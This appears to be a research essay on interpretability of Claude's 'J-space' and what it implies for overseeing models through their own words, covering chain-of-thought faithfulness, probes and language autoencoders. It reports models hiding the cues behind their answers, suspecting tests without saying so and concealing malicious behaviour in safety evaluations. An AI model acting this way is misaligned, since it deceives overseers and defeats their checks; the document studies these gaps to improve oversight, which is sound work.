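The lens assigns each vocabulary item its own direction in every layer. There are more items than dimensions, so adding up enough of these directions could produce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Each activation splits into a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder. In Claude, the J-space part accounted for at most a tenth of the variance. It had recognisable content only from about a third of the way through the network, and in the last few layers it mostly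 corresponded to the next word.

### Where the answers come from

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, Claude answered "Rugby".

That is not very surprising, since the lens looks for directions that affect what the model says. A more informative test is whether the rest of the activation has the same effect. The researchers recorded Claude's activations when they asked it about a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

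However, the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, which made the J-space part much stronger relative to the remainder than it normally is. The comparison therefore shows which part has more effect for its size, but not how much each contributes in ordinary use. In a more informative test, the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The remainder's effect on the answer disappeared, so the remainder had apparently been affecting the answer through the J-space.

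Models also use these directions when they reason without writing out the steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent "spider" without writing the word. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 such questions. One swap, from "France" to "China", changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

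Several operations took the same replaceable part as their input, which is the kind of reuse the Generality Constraint requires. But while swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with facts about countries, they worked in none of 48 with relations between numbers, at least at normal strength. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words do not match the ones it uses to calculate.

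### Fluent Spanish and the right-hand margin

In some tasks, a model uses information without drawing on the J-space version of it. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it, and translated "hello" as "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been present in the J-space during that task too, but the continuation didn't depend on it.

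In a second experiment, line length appeared in the J-space only when Claude was asked about it. Claude continued texts whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires keeping track of the current line's length. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't affect where they broke. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered "46". The same change now made it answer "65". When it was asked for only the first letter of the count, the change turned "F" into "S". The pattern held across 11 passages.

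The state that guides the line breaks resembles the household robot's state for a glass's distance from the edge of a table. It tracks the distance to an edge and affects what the model does there, whether or not a word for that distance is active. A line break is also roughly the closest a text model comes to moving, so this state fits Evans's account of spatial information.

### Reported, reportable and out of reach

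The J-space differs from the set of states a model can report. A state is reported if the model's answer expresses it, as "Rugby" did. It is reportable if the right question would lead the model to express it, which can happen in two ways.

The state may already be in the J-space before the model reports it. The researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and injected the direction for "lightning" while it read the message. Claude named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it said what the thought was. In other cases, the information may enter the J-space only because the model is asked about it, as happened with the length of the line. Similarly, Claude continued a sentence with an adjective where one was needed, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question was about parts of speech.

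A state is unreportable if no question brings it out, which is hard to establish because one can always try another question. How a model does arithmetic is a good candidate. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache recall an earlier finding that a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to its actual method. Gurnee and colleagues' results fit that finding. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order, but swapping 4 or 17 in the J-space had almost no effect. The first addition apparently took place outside the J-space, and only its result became available for report.

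Even when a model can put a state into words, the verbal version may be coarser than the state itself, as the word "red" is coarser than the shade a viewer sees. When Claude answers "46", it draws on a version of the count in the J-space, which may not preserve everything in the state that guides the line breaks. At the end of one 40-character line, for example, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". Researchers could check for this loss of detail by comparing Claude's stated counts with what a probe can read from the activations while Claude is only breaking lines.

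### Evaluations that stay silent

Some of the words the lens shows are evaluative. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", before Claude had written anything, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was 1,000 mg, it showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum". Before Anthropic trained the model to be an assistant, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at that point for both doses.

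In this case the evaluation appears before the reply expresses it, but in another experiment the reply almost never expressed it. The researchers asked Claude to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. Claude still argued for the unwanted option in 88% of cases, and in nearly all the others it ended its turn.

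"BUT" marks, by the lens's definition, a disposition to say "but", so the model could have reported this state, although it did not. It is less clear whether this state represents the option as bad, because "but" expresses contrast and the model may only have registered that the text was not what it would have written. The controls rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because "BUT" was much weaker after a factual mistake or a choice that made no sense for the person described. A better test would check whether the signal grows with the strength of the model's preference for the other option.

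When researchers told Claude not to think about a topic while it copied a sentence, the topic usually appeared in the lens anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% before assistant training. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the topic. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as self-monitoring but call that interpretation speculative, since the words could be a response to the instruction rather than to Claude's failure to follow it.

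The ablation experiments suggest that Claude can classify sentiment without silently working through other words first. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers. Claude could still tell positive from negative text about as well as before, although its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell to almost zero. This doesn't show that the evaluation involved no words, because about 25 directions are typically active and the researchers removed only ten. They also deliberately spared any word among the ten most likely to come next, which presumably included the right label. Claude expressed its evaluation in words, so the result gives no reason to think the evaluation was inexpressible.

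### The moral standard and the verdict

A model might judge that mocking a crying child is bad, and also be able to say that this is a moral matter rather than one of etiquette. Its ability to say so doesn't show whether the classification helped produce the judgment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, investigated this question in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

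The researchers wrote pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". In some pairs, the phrases differ morally. In others, they differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Some differ only in how good a thing is, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after drought. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They measured a model's verdict by how much more probability the model assigned to words like "good" and "acceptable" after the better phrase than after the worse one.

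The models could identify the standard. When the phrase ended in "is a matter of", each model's top-ranked standard among the five matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. Information about the standard was present even when the prompt didn't call for it. Liga and colleagues applied a Jacobian lens to the eight smallest models, using prompts that called only for a good-or-bad word. At the best layer, moral words scored higher for a moral phrase than for a phrase about another norm in 95% to 99% of comparisons.

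The verdict depended little on the lens's direction for moral words. In seven of the eight models, removing that direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, narrowed the gap between the two phrases of a moral pair by 2% to 11%. The effect on other pairs was smaller or absent.

Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. In each model, they tested the ten heads that had stood out in an earlier search for heads that affect moral answers. These heads contributed about the same share of the effect on answers for all the norms. Their share for moral pairs divided by their share for the other norms was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't. A classifier could identify the standard from these heads' output with 83% accuracy, but it did equally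 well with ten heads chosen at random. The information was therefore widely available, and decoding it gave little evidence of how the models used it.

So a model that explains "this is bad because it is immoral" could be right about the act and still misdescribe how it reached its verdict. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers removed the direction from only one layer at one position, and other copies of the information may have survived. A verdict can also respond to moral reasons without using the category of morality, as when someone is appalled at the mockery of a child without first classifying it as immoral.

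Conwell's team found that in vision networks, a regression fitted to the beauty of faces predicted almost nothing about the beauty of other pictures. Liga and colleagues, by contrast, found an effect that generalised widely. They took the average difference in activation between the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs and added it to the models' activations. This made the verdicts more favourable for every kind of pair, including the harvests, in all 14 models. A single direction that applies to cruelty, bad manners and poor harvests would be expected if the models had a general concept of good and bad. But the study measured the probability of favourable words, so a direction that simply made those words more likely would have the same effect.

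### How much of a workspace it is

The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists largely of specialised processes that run in parallel and outside awareness. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space of limited capacity that all these processes can draw on. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space plays a similar functional role, and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

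Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They are impressed that the structure emerged in training without anyone designing it, and that swapping its contents changes reports and inferences but not routine processing. On their view, being conscious of information is the same thing as having it enter the workspace. They still see large differences from people, including the model's lack of a body, lasting memories of a conversation, and brain-like activity that sustains itself without input.

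Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems, are more cautious. They think the experiments strongly support the claim that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, because the lens selects directions by how much they influence future words, and each direction might have that influence through its own mechanism. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

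The weaker claim is enough to address what a model can put into words, whether reportable states share one mechanism or use many. Butlin and colleagues raise another doubt that matters more. If Claude has a true workspace, they expect it to contain concepts, and they expect the J-space to match it only partly because vocabulary items correspond poorly to concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have a direction although they share a meaning, while "sheepdog" may have none.

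### Unspoken or nonconceptual?

That mismatch makes it risky to infer that a state outside the J-space is nonconceptual. The lens can't name anything that needs more than one vocabulary item. In a transcript about blackmail, it showed only "black", and when photosynthesis was an unspoken step toward the answer, it showed "phot". Such fragments are no reason to think that a language model lacks the concept of blackmail.

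Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions that put some previously unnamed content into words, which shows how far the boundary depends on the vocabulary. The "template lens" finds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages just before the word appears. It recovered "blackmail" as a whole word, and swapping its direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The "oracle lens" uses another trained model to propose short phrases. For the Tylenol message, these included "this dosage be toxic", which is closer to a thought than the single word "dangerous".

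Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping. In the researchers' comparison, the SAE features furthest outside the J-space included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers. These have no single-word name, but people can describe them easily. Whether the model has the matching concepts depends on what else it can do with these features, which the lens doesn't measure.

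Some of the evidence favours nonconceptual states. The researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" became more prominent in the lens readout, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. The remaining part of the probe therefore tracked the code Claude was shown, much as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal even to people who know they are equal. But imagining something isn't believing it, so this is a weak version of the insulation test.

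In another experiment, the researchers replaced a country's name with a numerical blend of two countries' names. In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the layers, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. This looks like a change from analog to digital in Dretske's sense, which would be a natural place for concepts to begin. But the change doesn't mark the boundary of the J-space, because the activation outside the J-space changed in the same way a few layers later.

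The state that guides line breaks remains the best candidate in this work. Claude has the concept forty-six and can apply it on request, but it doesn't seem to use that ability when breaking a line. This supports the state view but not yet the content view, because these experiments don't show whether the state could represent that a line is *not* 46 characters long without representing some other length.

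Presence in the J-space isn't proof of a concept either. The lens gives an unordered list of words, so if it showed "betrayal", "Ann" and "Bob", a reader couldn't tell who had betrayed whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may bind such items together in ways the lens can't detect. Butlin and colleagues similarly imagine separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Any moral judgement more complicated than "dangerous" will probably depend on that kind of structure.

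### From text to images and movements

Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiments on text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists image recognition among the things the lens revealed, but the image appears to have been a face made of typed characters.

In principle, the lens needs only activations and a vocabulary, so researchers could apply it at the positions that hold the patches of a photograph. They would probably have to recalculate the average on prompts with pictures, because directions that matter for passing on visual information may have little effect in ordinary prose. The random outlines that Shahgir's team used would be good test images, since a VLM could match some of them without having names for them. Researchers could swap the J-space part of one outline's activations with another's, then do the same with the remainder.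 If the model's choice followed the remainder while the J-space part was held fixed, its answers about pictures could draw on wordless states in a way that its answers about text apparently don't.

Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a multimodal model the same image at different levels of contrast. If the J-space works like a human workspace, its contents should appear suddenly at some contrast level, while the activations in earlier layers strengthen gradually. The test would also suit value-relevant states. Researchers could make a picture of a dog more threatening in small steps and check whether some part of the model changes with every step while "dangerous" appears in the lens all at once.

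Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space consists of words because language models only produce words. They predict that models that generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. By the same reasoning, a robot model might develop a part for movements. Some VLAs, such as RT-2, output actions as if they were words, so the existing formula would give each action its own direction. For a model with an action expert, researchers would have to replace W_U with a measure of how each activation affects the arm. They could then check whether a state such as "fragile" makes the model more likely to say the word, loosen its grip, or both.

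Dehaene and Naccache cite evidence that visual illusions which change what people report don't always change how they move. Researchers could test this directly in the household robot by showing it two discs of equal size, one surrounded by small circles and one by large ones, asking which is bigger, and measuring how wide the gripper opens for each.

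## What follows for oversight that relies on what models say?

People check on AI models mostly by reading their answers, explanations and written reasoning. There is an argument that this practice, verbal oversight, is bound to have gaps:

1. Some value-relevant states guide what a model does.
2. Some of those states are not reportable, whatever one asks.
3. Verbal oversight detects only what a model reports.
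4. So verbal oversight misses some causes of behaviour that matter.

Premise 1 is fairly secure where "value" means success at a task. Lei and colleagues, for example, made a robot succeed more often by changing states that distinguished its successes from its failures. Nobody has shown the same for a robot state that tracks harm to people. Premise 3 is slightly too strong, because a careful reader can sometimes infer a cause that the model hasn't mentioned.

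Premise 2 is the weakest, because one can always try another question. The best candidate in Claude, its method of adding numbers, has nothing to do with value. A robot's action expert produces no words, but the part of the model that handles words might hold the same information and be able to report it.

The conclusion still follows if premise 2 says only that some of these states go *unreported*, and there is much better evidence for that than for the claim that they are unreportable. Better questions or more training might bring out a state that is merely unreported, but detecting an unreportable one requires a method that doesn't rely on the model's reports.

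### Explanations of answers about pictures

Researchers often test explanations by planting a misleading cue and checking whether the model mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked a dozen VLMs which of two outlined objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The cue might be a written hint, asterisks around one option, or a thicker outline around one object. Each question came in two versions, with the cue favouring the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. When a model's answer followed the cue both times, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model had cited the cue as a factor in its reasoning.

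Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues fairly often, and the other models almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned an object's position or the thickness of its outline.

The same study used celebrity photographs in which most of the blond people are women. The models' accuracy at judging hair colour depended on gender, and many models mentioned the person's gender, but none gave it as a reason. When they sorted birds into water birds and land birds, by contrast, they often said they had relied on the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use. If so, the gender result supports only the weaker version of premise 2, since these models plainly have the word for gender.

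Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, show why counting unmentioned cues can mislead an overseer. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons and added marks to the picture that endorsed a wrong answer. On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it gave the endorsed answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention any cue. When the researchers also added a sentence endorsing the same wrong answer, errors rose to 49 but those with no cue mentioned fell to six, so an overseer who tracked only the latter would have thought the model much improved.

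Of those 49 explanations, 35 mentioned the sentence and left out the marks. Asking the model to list its visual evidence and any cues before answering didn't help much. On 40 matched scenes, the number of silent errors fell from six to zero, while the total stayed at 39. Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues in 19 of 22 scenes on one task and never mentioned them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. The tasks were different, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

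Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test whether Qwen could identify the marks when asked about them directly. That experiment would be easy and would help show whether the silent errors came from a reportable state.

Planted cues are artificial, and Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) avoided them in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*. They used an image editor to make copies of about 3,400 pictures with one object removed, then measured how much this shifted eight VLMs' answer probabilities on about 5,300 questions. If explanations reflect what influenced an answer, they should mention an object more often when removing it makes a bigger difference. The correlation was weak, averaging 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on the other for reasoning written before the answer, and 0.30 and 0.26 for explanations written after it.

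This is surprising, because only reasoning that comes first can influence the answer. Some of the difference may be noise. In a check on one model, the researchers ran 500 pictures through the editor with instructions to change nothing. These edits still shifted the model's answers 57% as much as removing an object did when it reasoned first, and 36% as much when it answered first. Such random shifts would weaken the correlation even if the reasoning accurately reported what influenced the answers.

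Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a second VLM could work out what caused the first model's answer by reading its reasoning. They put whole maths problems inside pictures, so that the only text about the answer was a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In one condition, they told the second model that there might have been a hint. In the other, they asked it only whether the first model had relied mainly on text or on the picture.

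With reasoning-trained models, the monitor did better when prompted to look for a hint. Otherwise, it tended to mistake the hint's influence for genuine visual reasoning, because the long, fluent text had incorporated the hint. With the other models, the open question worked better. Their short reasoning often contradicted the picture, so the monitor could infer the hint's influence even when the model hadn't mentioned it. This kind of inference is the exception to premise 3, but it fails for reasoning-trained models, whose reasoning people most often monitor. In practice, an overseer rarely knows which cue to look for.

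Checking final answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) found cases where a model misdescribed a picture in its reasoning but still gave the right answer.

### Plans and movements

Some robot models write a plan before they move. The movement may not match the plan, or it may match even though the plan didn't influence it.

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to alternate between short written plans and movements. On ten familiar simulated tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures occurred because its movements didn't follow them. In one case, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese, so someone who read only the plan would not have seen the error.

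Driving models show larger gaps. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) studied models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check five links, such as whether the description fitted the camera image and whether the path carried out the named manoeuvre. A model trained only to imitate recorded drives passed all five checks in 27.7% of about 20,000 German scenes. Rewarding accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward from a critic that penalised inconsistencies raised it to 61.4% but slightly reduced accuracy.

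Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it. A model could work out its path without using its stated reasoning and still write an explanation that matches. To rule that out, one would have to replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning and see whether the car turned.

They also edited 66 scenes to add hazards such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. The path of their most consistent model responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%), and its reasoning did so in 12 (18.2%). Both responded, for matching reasons, in 5 (7.6%). If paths and reasoning had responded independently, both would have done so in about four scenes, so reading the reasoning would have revealed very little about whether the car was going to react.

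In at least nine scenes, the path responded to the added hazard but the reasoning didn't. This is the closest so far to direct evidence for the weaker version of premise 2 in a case that involves danger. But the sample is small, Gemini both added the hazards and judged the responses, and a car that was already slowing down could have counted as responding. The opposite also happened when a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but produced a path that sped up.

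*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the reasoning has any influence. Removing the written reasoning from trained driving models changed their planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them greatly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten driving models and three general VLMs on 7,285 questions about what affects the car, such as what would change if a green light turned red. The best model scored 70.6%, and models that answered better didn't predict better paths for the altered scenes. However, a comparison across so few models is weak evidence, and it can't show whether any one model's answers and paths have a common cause.

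### Deliberate plans and quick reactions

Defenders of verbal oversight can reasonably reply that the behaviour that worries overseers most, such as long-term deception, takes hard, many-step reasoning, which seems to depend on reportable states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude still spoke fluently when the researchers suppressed its J-space, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

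Written steps also seem to contribute more to a model's answer when the task is hard. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut off the written reasoning of reasoning-trained models at various points. Accuracy on maths problems with diagrams rose steadily as the models kept more of their reasoning, but it barely changed on science questions, most of which the models could answer at once.

But a state can be reportable without appearing in the text. For example, Claude argued for an option it hadn't preferred while "BUT" was active in its J-space. The reply is therefore more reassuring to someone who can read the J-space than to someone who can read only the output.

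The reply doesn't cover quick perceptual reactions. Suppose the household robot is carrying a kettle and a child's hand appears beside it. Swerving takes only one pass from the camera to the action expert, with no intermediate conclusions to keep track of. In Wu's design, the written plan stays the same while the arm moves, until the model switches back to writing. A hand that appears in the meantime can change the movement but not the plan, so the text won't show whether the robot swerved.

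This gap is less alarming as a source of deception, because a single reaction can't amount to a scheme, but a robot can still hurt someone without planning to. It might also leave slightly less room around people in wheelchairs than around people on foot, and its written plans could all be accurate yet leave out this difference. An overseer would find it only by measuring many movements.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

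The reply also assumes that models do their hard reasoning in words, which some developers are trying to change. In latent visual reasoning, a VLM stops writing for a few steps, usually 6 to 12, and feeds its activations back in as input without turning them into words. This is meant to let the model "imagine" a close-up or a rotated shape before it continues writing.

So far, the vectors seem to contribute little to the models' answers. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors in four such models with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or skipped them. For every model and both main sets of questions, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two percentage points of normal. The training data probably explains this, because the vectors mostly encoded a crop of the original picture, which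 the model could already see. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes the picture as a parallel route to the answer.

Viveiros and colleagues then masked the relevant part of each picture and supplied it only through the vectors, so the model could not get it from the picture. The model they trained this way scored 75% with the correct vectors and about 60% with uninformative ones, so it had learned to use them. On puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where guessing gives 25%, another model scored 86% with the correct vectors but only 33% with those it produced itself. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that such vectors become nearly identical as the reasoning continues.

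Even when a model's reasoning includes pictures, the words appear to affect its answers more. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* that corrupting the visual steps hardly changed the answers, while corrupting the written steps changed them a lot.

This is good for verbal oversight, but it may not last, because the obstacles look like ordinary engineering problems. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several robot models from the same year that plan in vectors. The title of one includes the phrase "verbalizable latent planning", which would preserve some access for overseers. A model that learned to solve rotation puzzles with vectors it couldn't describe would be doing hard, many-step reasoning that it couldn't report. Those vectors would also be good candidates for nonconceptual content, since they would represent a shape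 at a definite angle and, like a map, have no obvious way to express "not".

### Adding a probe

A linear probe reads activations directly, so it can detect a hazard that the model's output omits. But someone has to name the property first and label examples of it. This is manageable for a glass near the edge of a table, much harder for moral properties, on which labellers may disagree, and impossible for a danger that nobody has thought of.

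A probe can also add less to a verbal report than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a robot encounters 1,000 scenes, of which 50 are hazardous. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its verbal reports catch 60% of the hazards and miss 20. A probe catches 90% and misses 5. The number that both miss depends on how the misses overlap:

| Relation between the misses | Missed by the report | Missed by the probe | Missed by both |
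|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Independent | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Complete overlap | 20 | 5 | 5 |

If the misses are independent, the probe misses 10% of the 20 hazards that the report missed, so both miss 2. If the report misses every hazard that the probe misses, the pair is no better than the probe alone.

The model's report and the probe are likely to miss the same hazards when both fail for the same reason. If the image encoder doesn't register clear liquid on a pale floor, neither monitor can detect it. Their misses should overlap less when the encoder registers the hazard but the language model fails to use that information, as in many of the encoder comparisons by Fu and colleagues. The probe would also learn to repeat the report's mistakes if engineers labelled its training scenes by reading the model's own reports.

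To estimate the overlap, engineers could run the probe on the hazards that the report missed. They would need a much larger test set, because with only twenty such scenes, chance could easily change a count of 2 by one or two. They would also have to count false alarms. If the probe flagged 10% of the 950 safe scenes, it would raise 95 false alarms alongside its 45 correct ones, and people might start to ignore it.

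### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require anyone to name the property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for Claude from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

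L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. A description earns a good score if it contains what the reconstructor needs. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model suspected the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. The NLAs also revealed cases in which Claude appeared to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so.

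The main weakness of these descriptions is confabulation. For a passage about a dynasty, the description might name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions. They also tested a description by editing it. Claude had apparently planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", so they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

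Anything about a state that the verbalizer can't put into words also ends up in the missing 20% to 40% of the variance, together with noise and anything it left out because it contributed little to the score. Even a small share of the variance can matter a great deal, as it did when π0.5 failed with Grant and colleagues' SAE reconstruction. Words can convey fine detail in principle, because a description can include a number such as "2.3 centimetres from the edge".

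An NLA for a robot model would also need a different design. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, and a copy of an action expert can't write. A copy of the robot's language model could be used instead, but it would have to learn to interpret activations from a different network.

### Training what a model would say

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change the contents of the J-space, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but they didn't train its behaviour in the uninterrupted task. If the model reasons silently with the same states it uses for reports, changing what it would say should also change what it does.

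Dishonesty scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in one comparison and from 0.38 to 0.05 in another. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space during the ordinary task, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that reportable states influence behavior even when the model reports nothing.

The method reduces bad behaviour but doesn't help anyone detect what remains, and it could make detection harder. After this training, the word "honest" in the J-space is weaker evidence that a model is being honest, because developers trained the model to have it there. There is also little reason to expect the training to affect a state that bypasses the J-space, such as one that controls how tightly a gripper closes.

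### Tests of behaviour

Tests of behaviour don't depend on what a model can report. Researchers change one thing in a scene, such as replacing an oven glove with a hand, and see whether the robot moves differently. With good controls, they can find an influence that is missing from the model's explanations.

Such tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. References to being tested appeared more often in NLA descriptions from evaluation transcripts than in those from real conversations. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during some safety tests, and removing them could reveal hidden malicious behaviour.

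Wu's team built a test that runs while the robot works. The model writes a plan and proposes ten sequences of movements. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end, and GPT-4o checks the predicted outcome against the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. The robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time on familiar tasks. With a new camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 percentage points better than the next best method.

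The check takes about a third of a second, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 17 centimetres. It also needs an accurate simulator, which is much harder to provide in a real kitchen. To save time, GPT-4o receives only the starting picture, the predicted final picture and the plan. If the plan is to put the kettle on the shelf and the kettle ends up there, the movement passes, even if the kettle came within a centimetre of someone's hand on the way.
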